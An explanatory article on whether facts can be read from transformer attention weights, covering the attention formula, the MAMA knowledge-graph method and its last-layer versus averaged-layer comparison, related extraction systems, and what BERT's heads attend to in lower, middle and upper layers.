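# Reading facts from transformer attention: last layer or averaged layers, and whether attention explains a model's answers

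## What is an attention weight, and what would it mean to read a fact from one?

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a transformer computes while it processes a text. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models; *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Each weight belongs to a pair of tokens (words, or pieces of words) and sets how much information from one goes into the model's next description of the other. Because the weights link words to words, they look readable. *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020) used the weights of BERT and GPT-2 to build a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. It reported that weights from the last layer worked better than an average over all layers. Other researchers dispute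 whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Both the choice of layers and this dispute depend on what a weight is and what "reading a fact" from it means.

### How a transformer computes the weights

The model first cuts the text into tokens. BERT, which Google released in 2018, draws its tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Each token starts as a vector, which in BERT-base, the smaller version, is a list of 768 numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

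Inside each layer several attention heads run in parallel. An attention head has its own learned matrices, which turn the hidden state of token *i* into three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. (In BERT-base each has 64 numbers.) The head multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of token *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. This dot product is the raw score for the pair. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares:

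$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here α*ij* is the attention weight that token *i* gives token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens and *d*k is the length of the query and key vectors. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula divides by √*d*k because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax towards giving all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would leave the model with almost no signal to learn from.

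The formula makes the weights from one token always sum to 1, even if the text contains nothing relevant to that token. The weights also depend on direction. The weight from "Dylan" to "songwriter" comes from a different query and key than the weight from "songwriter" to "Dylan", so the two can differ widely.

The head then uses the weights to mix the values, and an output matrix *W*O brings the mixture back to the size of a hidden state:

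$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The original paper writes this step as one large matrix applied to the outputs of all heads laid end to end. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) uses an equivalent form in which each head has its own output matrix and the layer adds up the results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) takes the same view and concludes that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over. A weight of 0.67 on "Dylan" therefore means that the head took most of its mixture from that position, but a reader can't tell from the weight whether the head carried over the man's profession, the fact that the word is a name, or almost nothing.

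A large weight also doesn't show that the head mattered. Michel and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and most removals changed the model's accuracy very little.

Attention weights don't show what the rest of the layer does. A residual connection adds the heads' output to the old hidden state instead of replacing it, so information can pass up through the layers at its own position without appearing in any attention weight. A feed-forward block then transforms each hidden state separately, using two more learned matrices with a simple non-linear function between them, and the layer adds that result too. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the hidden state as a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers so far have added (they leave aside a rescaling step). With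 the sizes that Devlin and colleagues give, the feed-forward blocks of BERT-base hold about 57 million of its 110 million parameters (the numbers set during training), so attention maps leave out the work of roughly half the model.

Above the first layer, an attention weight links two hidden states, each of which may already contain information from other words. Labelling the weight with the words at those two positions is therefore a convenient simplification.

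### BERT reads both ways, GPT only backwards

In BERT, every token can give weight to every other token, before or after it. Training consists largely of picking 15% of the tokens, replacing most of these with a [MASK] token, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also adds a [CLS] token at the start of each input and a [SEP] token at the end of each part.

GPT-type models predict the next token, so they must not have access to it. Each token can therefore give weight only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this in the text-generating part of their model by setting the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly 0. Current GPT-type models still broadly work this way. *DySCO* (2026), which proposes a method for long texts, describes each head as producing a distribution over the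 tokens so far at every step.

In "Dylan is a songwriter", BERT has a weight from "Dylan" forward to "songwriter" and another one back. In GPT-2 the forward weight is always 0, regardless of what the model has learned, so only the weight from "songwriter" back to "Dylan" could reflect the fact.

### Ten tokens, 14,400 weights

An attention map is the table of all weights that one attention head computes for one text. For ten tokens, including special ones, it has 10 × 10 = 100 entries. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 maps and 14,400 weights. The number of weights grows with the square of the text's length, so a passage of 128 tokens yields about 2.4 million. A GPT-type model with the same number of layers and heads would have 55 usable entries per map for the ten tokens, or 7,920 in all.

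BERT-base has 144 attention heads, so the question "How much weight does 'Dylan' give to 'is'?" has 144 answers. To get a single number, the person reading the weights has to choose which layers to use and whether to combine them (layer aggregation). They also have to choose how to merge the maps of several heads into one (head reduction), for instance by taking the mean or the maximum. The model itself never computes an average attention map; each head applies its own weights to its own values.

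A smaller choice is how to combine the weights for words that the model has split into pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), where about 8% of the words in the data were split, sums the weights going to a word's pieces and averages the weights coming from them. The weights from each word then still add up to 1.

### Stated facts and stored facts

A fact in a knowledge graph is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dylan, is, songwriter). A language model can be related to such a triple in two quite different ways.

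Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Dylan is a songwriter." This is a stated fact, with all three parts present in the text. Separate software picks out the noun phrases, "Dylan" and "songwriter". A search then starts at "Dylan" and follows large attention weights. In their illustration, the step to "is" scores 0.3 and the step from "is" to "songwriter" scores 0.4, so the triple's total score is 0.7. The search uses the weights to choose the words that express the relation.

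With the last word removed, the example becomes "Dylan is a ___." If the model can supply "songwriter", it has a stored fact, meaning one that comes from its parameters rather than the input. The answer cannot be read from the attention weights, even in principle, because they only divide a total of 1 among the tokens present, and "songwriter" is not one of them. The answer appears at the end, when the model turns the final hidden state at the gap into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Attention may well have helped to put the right information in that hidden state, but tracing how it got there would require examining what the heads carried, as well as the feed-forward blocks.

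The gap-filling test for stored facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They say a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT-large's first choice was correct for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. These scores are now of historical interest, but the paper's cautions still apply. Wording affects the result, so Petroni and colleagues regard a score as a lower bound on what the model knows. A correct answer may also only reflect which names tend to occur together in the training text. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes a later test, BEAR, that works for both BERT-type and GPT-type models. It gives the model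 several complete statements, one true and the others with plausible wrong objects, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

In the 2020 knowledge-graph paper, Wang and colleagues say that they recover knowledge stored in the model, and they call the attention matrices "the container of the knowledge". But the model produces an attention map only when someone runs a text through it, and only the parameters persist between texts. They describe their method more accurately when they compare it with the gap-filling test, since the method generates a whole triple from a sentence, while the test requires recall. Stored knowledge could still play a part, because it may shape the attention weights, and the method discards triples whose total attention is too low, which Wang and colleagues assume match the model's knowledge poorly. But the same search would also produce a triple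 from the false sentence "Dylan is a dentist", and only that threshold could reject it. A correct triple from a true sentence therefore doesn't show whether the model already knew the fact.

In ordinary use, a model may draw on both facts stated in the prompt and facts stored in its parameters. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, gave models the same gap-filling questions with a passage of text added, which made an answer available from outside the parameters. Recent papers call the two sources "context" and "parametric memory", and Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, point out that users cannot tell which one an answer came from. There is some evidence that models use different attention heads for the two sources. *Understanding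 In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that require recall with tasks that require understanding the prompt, and in most of the models tested, the most influential heads differed between the two kinds of task.

### What a model contains and what it uses

Researchers often study what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal values. For example, they could train a probe to predict people's occupations from the hidden states of their names. If it does well on names that weren't in its training data, the occupation is decodable from those hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons not to conclude much more than that. A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, so some researchers also train it on random labels to see how well it does. A more serious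 problem is that the model may never use the information the probe finds. Reading a relation from an attention map by taking the largest weight as the prediction amounts to using a probe without training. This avoids memorisation, but the model may still not use the information.

Explanations raise the same worry about what the model uses. Suppose a model completes "Dylan was born in ___", and a map of its attention shows heavy weight on "Dylan" and "born". Most people would find this explanation convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call such an explanation plausible, and call it faithful only if it reflects what the model used to reach its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who trusts a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.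 Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot settle whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Some tests don't rely on human opinion, such as erasing the tokens that the map marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that we should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs, rather than expect a yes or a no, because every explanation simplifies and a counter-example can always be found. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses both terms and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. It describes attention weights as one of several ways to score input tokens, alongside deleting tokens and computing gradients (how strongly the output reacts to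 small changes in the input).

### Extraction, location and explanation

When someone claims that attention exposes a model's knowledge, the claim can answer any of three questions.

An extraction method succeeds if it returns the right triples from a text. To test this, researchers compare its output with a list of known facts and measure what fraction of the returned triples are correct (precision) and what fraction of the known ones the method found (recall). Neither score depends on whether the model itself relies on the attention weights. An attention map that reliably picks out "is" between "Dylan" and "songwriter" is a good extraction tool even if the model would behave identically without that link.

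The question of location is which layers, attention heads or feed-forward blocks supply a stored fact, such as "songwriter" when the sentence breaks off before that word. A high attention weight is at most a hint about this. Interventions give stronger evidence. In a knockout, for instance, researchers block chosen attention links during a run and measure how the output changes.

Another goal is to explain why the model gave this answer to this input. The fact may have been in the text or in the parameters, and the answer may be wrong. If it is wrong, there is no correct triple to compare with, so the explanation has to be judged by its faithfulness to what the model did.

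## What did the comparison of the last layer with the mean of all layers find?

Wang and colleagues found that their method recovered facts more accurately from the attention weights of BERT's last layer than from weights averaged over all its layers. The comparison covered only BERT-base and a fifth of the test entities from one dataset. They report it briefly in an appendix, where they explain how they chose the settings for their main experiments, and they give the two scores only in a chart.

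The result concerns extracting facts from sentences that already state them. The score of the method, MAMA ("match and map"), depends on how many correct triples it produces at the end. Between the attention weights and that score, other steps find noun phrases, discard doubtful triples and translate the rest into the vocabulary of a database. A change of layers therefore affects the score only through these steps.

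### From a sentence to a database entry

MAMA uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to split the text into sentences and mark the noun phrases. Every pair of noun phrases in a sentence becomes a possible subject and object. The language model then processes each sentence once, with no extra training, and MAMA averages the last layer's attention heads into a single map.

MAMA then finds the words that express the relation by following large attention weights from the subject to the object and adding them up. Each search moves in only one direction, so MAMA also searches from right to left to find facts that a sentence states in reverse order.

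The score of 0.7 for (Dylan, is, songwriter) comes from an illustration in which the search keeps only one route. The illustration also gives the weights that this route passes over: "Dylan" gives 0.1 each to "a" and "songwriter", "is" gives 0.2 to "a", and "a" gives 0.2 to "songwriter". The actual experiments used a beam search, which keeps the six best routes at each step instead of one. With the same weights, a beam of six would find every route from "Dylan" to "songwriter":

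| Words between subject and object | Sum of weights | Sum divided by words in the triple |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.23 |
| is a | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.18 |
| a | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.10 |
| (none) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Is" and "is a" have the same sum. MAMA divides the sum by the length of the triple to penalise longer triples, so "is" scores higher.

Three filters follow. The divided score must exceed 0.005. Wang and colleagues also require the relation phrase to occur with at least 10 different subject–object pairs in the whole collection of texts, which removes over-specific phrases such as "signed to Sam Peckinpah's film". Finally, the words of the relation must be adjacent in the sentence.

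All the routes in the table easily clear the 0.005 threshold, so the weights narrow the choice less than the illustration suggests. If only two words separate the subject from the object, there are at most four routes, and a beam of six keeps them all regardless of the weights, so attention can affect the output only through the threshold. (This follows from the algorithm; Wang and colleagues don't discuss it.) The weights have more influence when the gap is longer, because the number of routes doubles with each extra word.

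The "map" half of the method turns the surviving triples into database entries. MAMA uses a dictionary to link each noun phrase to an entity, and uses the surrounding words to choose between people or places with the same name. It treats a relation phrase and a Wikidata relation as equivalent if they often connect the same pairs of entities. One of the researchers then spent about a day checking the top 15 phrases for each relation. For example, (Dylan, is, songwriter) becomes an entry giving Bob Dylan's occupation as songwriter.

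### Scores on two knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues tested MAMA against two collections of known facts. The first came from TAC KBP, a 2013 evaluation task in which systems search 3.9 million documents for facts about given people and organisations. For the second, they used the text of English Wikipedia and 27.4 million facts from Wikidata. They compared MAMA with two programs for open information extraction, the task of pulling triples out of text without a fixed list of relations. Stanford OpenIE breaks sentences into clauses with a grammatical parser, and OpenIE 5.1 uses linguistic patterns. They put the triples from both programs through the same mapping step as MAMA's.

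The scores below are percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low.

| System | TAC KBP precision | TAC KBP recall | TAC KBP F1 | Wikidata F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE 5.1 | 56.98 | 14.54 | 23.16 | – |
| Stanford OpenIE | 61.55 | 17.35 | 27.07 | 16.77 |
| MAMA with BERT-base | 61.57 | 18.79 | 28.79 | – |
| MAMA with BERT-large | 61.69 | 18.99 | 29.05 | 21.22 |
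| MAMA with GPT-2 XL | 62.69 | 19.47 | 29.72 | 22.39 |

On TAC KBP, BERT-base has almost the same precision as Stanford OpenIE but higher recall. Of the 2,383 facts that the task's assessors had confirmed as correct, BERT-base found about 34 more than Stanford OpenIE, and GPT-2 XL found about 50 more. The gap on Wikidata is wider, at 5.6 points of F1 for GPT-2 XL. All of these MAMA results use the last layer. They show that the complete system worked better than two older programs on these tests, but not how other layers would perform.

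They are also a rather indirect measure of what the attention search found. In sample output from BERT-large, the triple (Alexander Haig, devoted his, soldier) maps to the fact that Haig's title was soldier. Another triple links "Marshall" to "a Tony Award-winning Broadway producer" with only a comma as the relation, and maps to the title "producer". Both facts are correct and would be useful in a database, but a comma doesn't express a profession. The mapping table supplied that part, with help from the noun phrases on either side.

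An error analysis supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues examined the facts counted as incorrect in the GPT-2 XL version's output for 100 Wikipedia documents. Wrong noun phrases from spaCy caused 33.1% of these errors, and gaps in the relation table caused 18.3%. Another 23.8% were true facts missing from Wikidata, such as Dylan's residence in Nashville. Bad relation phrases account for the remaining quarter or so, and these are the errors that better attention weights could most directly prevent. The weights can also affect recall, but the researchers blame missed facts mainly on the noun phrases too.

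### How strong is the evidence for the last layer?

Wang and colleagues compared the last layer with the mean of all layers on a random 20% sample of the people and organisations in the TAC KBP task. They varied one setting at a time with BERT-base and kept the best value for all later experiments. They also found that averaging the last layer's attention heads worked better than taking their maximum. They don't say whether they left the 20% sample out of the main TAC KBP test, but the Wikidata experiment used separate texts.

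A fifth of the task is a small sample. If it resembled the whole, it contained about 480 known facts, and MAMA with BERT-base would find about 90 of them while returning about 145 triples. One point of F1 would then be about three facts, so a lead of half a point would mean very little, though chance would be unlikely to explain a lead of several points. The text reports no repeat with a different random fifth, which would have been an easy way to check whether the result held.

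The other settings create a more serious problem. When Wang and colleagues switched from the last layer to the mean of all layers, they kept every other setting at its default, including the score threshold of 0.005. Those defaults were the values that worked best with the last layer. A token's weights add up to 1 either way, but averaging over 12 layers tends to even out the extremes, so fewer routes should score close to zero. The same threshold would then reject fewer triples, and precision could fall even if the averaged map ranked the triples just as well. This is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Choosing a separate threshold for each setting would have removed the doubt.

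The comparison also didn't test any other layer by itself, such as layer 8 or layer 11, so it doesn't show that the last layer is the best one. Most single layers might beat the mean, because averaging blurs patterns that are sharp in one layer. Or the upper half of the model might work well, with the last layer being decent but not the best in that half. Each of these possibilities fits the finding, but they would lead to different advice about which layer to use.

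Wang and colleagues explain their result by saying that attention in lower layers reflects low-level linguistic knowledge, which matters less for facts. They cite Clark and colleagues' study of BERT for this but don't test it, which would require at least comparing a mean over the upper layers with a mean over the lower ones. It's also not obvious that linguistic knowledge would make facts harder to find. In "Dylan signed Albert Grossman", the relation is the verb and the two names are its subject and object, so an attention head that linked verbs to their objects would help find this triple.

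#### No baseline without attention

The paper doesn't test a baseline that replaces the model's attention with something trivial, such as random numbers or a preference for the nearest word, while keeping the noun phrases, filters and mapping table the same. In a sentence like "Dylan is a songwriter", either baseline would have a good chance of returning "is", because there is hardly anything else to return. If random weights scored, say, 25 on TAC KBP, most of MAMA's 28.79 would come from the other steps, and the choice of layer would affect only the last few points. If they scored 10, the attention weights would clearly contribute a lot to MAMA's score. We can't tell how much they contribute by comparing MAMA with Stanford OpenIE, because that program finds triples in an entirely different way.

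This gap also matters for the claim about stored knowledge. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher scores of larger models as a sign that these models store more facts. But MAMA only picks out words from the input, so larger models may score higher because they analyse sentences better. The difference is also small on TAC KBP. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but its F1 is only 1.65 points higher.

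#### GPT-2 used a setting chosen on BERT

Wang and colleagues ran the test on BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and then also used the last layer for BERT-large and four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and its last layer may not behave like BERT's.

The paper also doesn't explain how the search handled GPT-2's attention weights. In the illustration, the step from "Dylan" to "is" uses a forward weight, which in GPT-2 is always 0. If MAMA followed the illustration literally, every left-to-right route in GPT-2 would score 0 and fall below the threshold, and MAMA would lose the many facts stated in subject–object order. The GPT-2 versions scored about as well as the BERT versions, so the program presumably did something else, such as using the weight from the later word back to the earlier one. Differences between the two families' results may therefore partly reflect which weights the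 search used. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to training. They suggest that BERT's fill-in-the-gap objective recovers more knowledge (BERT had slightly higher recall than GPT-2 models of similar size) and that GPT-2's next-word objective captures it more accurately.

### The same method on standard extraction tests

Two years later, the same three researchers turned the method into *IELM* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2022), a benchmark of how much relational information language models contain. Its appendix again reports that the last layer beats the mean of all layers, with the same explanation. The comparison again uses BERT-base and a random 20% of the TAC KBP entities, with the same beam size and thresholds. The TAC KBP scores of all six models also match the 2020 scores after rounding. This looks like a second report of the original experiment, or at most an exact rerun, so it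 adds little to the evidence.

The error analysis in *IELM* gives the same three percentages as the earlier paper (33.1, 18.3 and 23.8), also from 100 documents, but attributes them to BERT-large instead of GPT-2 XL. At least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

*IELM* does add results on two standard tests of open information extraction, CaRB and Re-OIE2016. Here people wrote down the triples that each sentence expresses, and a program has to reproduce them. Scoring doesn't involve a table that translates phrases into database relations, so these tests come closer to asking whether the attention search found the right words. The results are much weaker:

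| System | TAC KBP F1 | CaRB F1 | Re-OIE2016 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, BERT-base | 28.8 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| Last-layer attention, GPT-2 XL | 29.7 | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 27.1 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| OpenIE 5 | 23.2 | 48.0 | 67.9 |
| OpenIE6 | 23.9 | 54.0 | 76.7 |

OpenIE6, a neural network trained on examples of correct extractions, scores more than twice as high as the attention method on both. Wang and colleagues point out that their system, unlike such networks, wasn't trained for the task. That is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to OpenIE 5, which relies mainly on linguistic patterns and still scores 48.0 on CaRB. They also acknowledge that their noun-phrase software makes mistakes and that their system searches for relation words only between the subject and object, while in 16.9% of the correct triples those words lie outside that span.

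The order of the systems almost reverses between the tests. Stanford OpenIE comes closest to the attention method on TAC KBP but is the weakest of the three older programs on the two standard tests. Wang and colleagues take the good TAC KBP and Wikidata scores to mean that language models are particularly strong on factual relations. The different scoring rules could explain at least part of the pattern, because a vague phrase like "devoted his" can still lead to a correct database entry but would score badly against a triple written by a person. Either way, the layer that scores best on TAC KBP might not score best on CaRB, and no one has published that comparison for this method.

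#### What happens when a trained model picks the triples

DeepEx came in between, and it uses attention for only part of the extraction process. In *Zero-Shot Information Extraction as a Unified Text-to-Triple Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of search through BERT-large to collect candidate triples. They averaged the attention heads of the last layer, citing the 2020 study, but didn't test that choice again, even though the 2020 result came from BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large has 24.

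DeepEx then ranks the candidates with a second BERT model, trained on 6.2 million Wikipedia sentences matched with 11 million triples to recognise which triple belongs to which sentence. The search also covers relation words outside the subject–object pair. The full system reached an F1 of 72.3 on the development set of OIE2016, another extraction benchmark. F1 fell to 38.8 when the system chose which triples to keep using only the attention scores, without the ranking model.

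Attention did better as a source of candidates. When the researchers kept the ranking model but replaced the search with RnnOIE, a supervised extraction program, F1 was 66.0. With an attention search limited to the words between subject and object, it was 67.3. Last-layer weights could therefore supply candidates about as good as a trained program's, and somewhat better ones when the search could go beyond those words, but they were a poor guide to which candidates were correct. MAMA has no trained ranker, so it relies on the weights and its filters to choose among candidates. On the OIE2016 test set it scored 36.6, against 59.6 for an older program, Open IE4. It came closer to Open IE4 on three smaller datasets and nearly matched it on one, a set of 500 sentences from news and the web, with 54.3 against 55.7.

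### Patent-KG reads layer 9

Zuo, Yin and Childs (2021) adopted the attention search in *Patent-KG* to build a knowledge graph for engineers from the abstracts of 457,815 patents. They averaged the 12 attention heads of BERT's ninth layer instead of using the last layer. They based this choice on work by Clark and colleagues, who had found attention heads that link verbs and prepositions to their grammatical objects. Zuo and colleagues wanted such links because most relations in their graph are verbs or verb phrases, and they judged that layer 9 covered the patterns they needed.

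Wang and colleagues cited a study of BERT to argue that attention to linguistic structure makes facts harder to find, while Zuo and colleagues used the same study to choose a layer whose attention captures grammar.

Zuo and colleagues search backwards, from object to relation to subject. In "the magnetic force provided levitates the shaft", the attention from "the shaft" to "levitates" is 0.7761, and from "levitates" to "the magnetic force" it is 0.2496, for a total of 1.0257. The route through "provided" totals only 0.5838, so the program returns (the magnetic force, levitates, the shaft). They justify the direction by saying that later words have taken in information from earlier ones, while the reverse may not hold. This would be a good reason with GPT-2, but in BERT every word can also draw on the words after it.

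Their program drops candidates that score below the median for all candidates in the same abstract, whereas MAMA uses a fixed threshold. The median adapts to the range of scores each layer produces, so it would have removed much of the worry about the 0.005 threshold in the comparison of the last layer with the mean.

Zuo and colleagues tried only layer 9, so their results can't show whether it was a good choice. In their main test, they looked for 180 engineering terms in the graph and found 82% of them, but the graph's terms come from noun-phrase recognition, not from attention. To test the relations, they checked whether 19 expressions such as "accelerate" and "connect to" appeared in the graph, and 67% did. The graph has almost 11 million links, so an expression can appear somewhere in it even if the program didn't use it correctly in a particular sentence. The researchers report no precision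 for the triples and say the method does poorly on passive and very long sentences.

### Later systems read the model's output

MAMA searched the attention weights, whereas Christofidellis, Manica and colleagues (2020), in *Understood in Translation*, trained transformers to translate text into a list of relation types, for example that a chemical affects a disease. Their system didn't produce full triples. A combination of 20 such models identified every relation type correctly for 92% of the texts in WebNLG, one of their datasets. On the harder DocRED, a combination of six did so for 57%. These models needed labelled training examples, which MAMA was meant to do without.

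General-purpose language models have since removed much of that need. In 2025 and 2026, people who build knowledge graphs usually give a model a passage and ask it to write the triples in a fixed format. They then merge different names for the same person or thing and make the relations consistent. To collect facts stored in the model, they ask it what it knows about one entity without giving it a passage, turn the answer into triples, and then ask about each new entity that comes up.

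Neither procedure requires choosing a layer or combining attention heads. But both let a model write freely, so it can add a relation that the passage doesn't contain. MAMA largely avoids this problem because it takes its relation phrases word for word from the sentence.

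## What do attention heads look at in lower, middle and upper layers?

Wang and colleagues explained why the last layer did better by saying that attention weights in lower layers hold low-level linguistic knowledge. They cited Clark and colleagues' study of BERT and *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* by Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020). Neither study looked for facts, and neither shows that the lower layers specialise in grammar. The attention heads that best match grammatical relations are mostly in BERT's middle layers, while many heads in the lowest layers link neighbouring words or spread their weight over the whole text. Clark and colleagues' measurements suggest a different reason to be wary of averaging over layers, which is that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention goes to [SEP], a token that only marks where a part of the input ends.

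### Lower layers: neighbouring words and broad averages

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Some heads depend mainly on position. Five give more than half of their weight to the next token on average (two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6), and four give more than half to the previous token (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8). Other heads, especially in lower layers, typically give no single word more than 10% of their weight, so their output is roughly an average of the whole passage.

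Ramsauer and colleagues measured this breadth more systematically. Their paper is mainly about Hopfield networks, an older type of neural network that stores patterns and retrieves the ones most similar to a query. They prove that one retrieval step in a modern version of such a network is the same calculation as attention. The step can return a single stored pattern or an average of many, and they wanted to know which of these BERT's heads do. They therefore counted how many of a token's largest weights it takes to reach a total of 0.90. For weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the count is two. They then classified each head by its median count, relative to the length of the text:

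| Weights needed to reach 0.90 | In a text of 512 tokens | Where such heads are common in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 of all tokens | More than 256 | First layer |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| Up to 1/32 | Up to 16 | Layers 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that many lower heads don't need weights that depend on the text, and propose replacing those weights with a fixed bell-shaped curve over positions. If they are right, the weights of those heads contain almost no grammatical or factual information about a particular sentence.

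In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in BERT-large. They sorted its 384 heads into four groups by how far their attention reaches and how much of it goes to special tokens and punctuation. About 26% of the heads had broad attention, and most of these were in the early layers. The model had been trained to find answers to questions in a passage. Removing all the broad heads lowered its accuracy only from 82.9% to 79.9%.

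Wang and colleagues may well be right that the lowest layers are a poor place to look for facts. But judging by the two studies they cite, the reason is that attention heads there average broadly or attend to fixed positions, and "linguistic knowledge" is a misleading name for either.

### Middle layers: grammar

To test for grammar, Clark and colleagues used newspaper sentences in which people had marked how the words depend on each other. For every head, they took the word that received the most weight as that head's prediction. They compared the result with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. These are some of the best heads:

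| Relation | Layer of the best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and its noun | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 7 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and its noun | 4 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Subject and its verb | 8 | 58.5% | 45.5% |

All the best heads listed are in layers 4 to 9. Some barely beat the fixed-distance rule, and no single head does well on grammar as a whole. The best finds the right word 34.5% of the time, although a trained combination of all heads does much better. A head in layer 5 is fairly good at linking expressions for the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and an earlier name. It picks a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two expressions and 69% for a small set of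 hand-written rules.

The direction of these links matters for fact extraction. In the best heads for direct objects and subjects, the object or subject attends to its verb. MAMA searches left to right, so it needs weights from the subject to the verb and then from the verb to the object. Only the first step matches a direction in which these heads work well. Patent-KG's backward search has the opposite problem. It also reads layer 9, which contains the best head for objects of prepositions, but the best head for objects of verbs is in layer 8.

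GPT-2 has a comparable pattern, though its peak comes earlier. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured how much of the attention in the smallest, 12-layer version of GPT-2 connects grammatically related words. Across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, this share was highest in the third to fifth layers. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a head tracks grammar. The head with the best match attends to the previous token whatever the words are, and it scores well because adjacent words in these sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related.

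### Why does half of the attention go to [SEP]?

The middle layers also attend heavily to [SEP], which receives more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in most of Clark and colleagues' passages, so evenly spread attention would give the two tokens together about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suspect that a head uses [SEP] as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words that aren't nouns give most of their weight to [SEP]. If [SEP] were instead collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use, it should give weight to words throughout the passage, but in the heads concerned it gives over 90% to itself and the other [SEP].

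They tested this by calculating how strongly BERT's predictions react to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, slightly changing that attention has very little effect on the predictions. This fits the no-op reading, although small changes can't show what would happen if attention to [SEP] were removed altogether.

Guan and colleagues found that about 13% of the heads in BERT-large, mainly in higher layers, give most of their weight to special tokens and punctuation. When they removed these heads, question-answering accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, to 81.4%. When they kept the heads but forced them to weight all tokens equally, accuracy fell to 53.2%. This is probably because the heads normally add very little, but equal weighting made them add a lot of irrelevant information.

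This makes the classes in Ramsauer and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because they counted weights without recording which tokens received them. A head that gives 95% of its weight to [SEP] needs only one or two tokens to reach 0.90, so it looks highly focused. The narrowest heads are common in layers 6 to 8, where [SEP] also receives most of the attention. Some of these heads may be precise, like the one for direct objects, but others may do nothing most of the time.

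### Upper layers: punctuation, names and the training task

In BERT's upper layers, heads often give their weight to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues found that the last layer stands out because [CLS] spreads its weight about as broadly as if it gave equal shares to 49 tokens (an entropy, or measure of spread, of 3.89 nats). They link this to BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage follows another. The model makes this judgement from the final hidden state of [CLS], which therefore has to contain information about the whole input.

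Ramsauer and colleagues also link the upper layers to the training task, suggesting that the medium-breadth heads there collect the information the task requires, but they don't test this hypothesis. Guan and colleagues compared BERT-large models after different kinds of training and found that most heads kept their type. The changes were mainly in the highest layers, which suggests that what a last layer's attention weights show depends partly on what the model was last trained to do.

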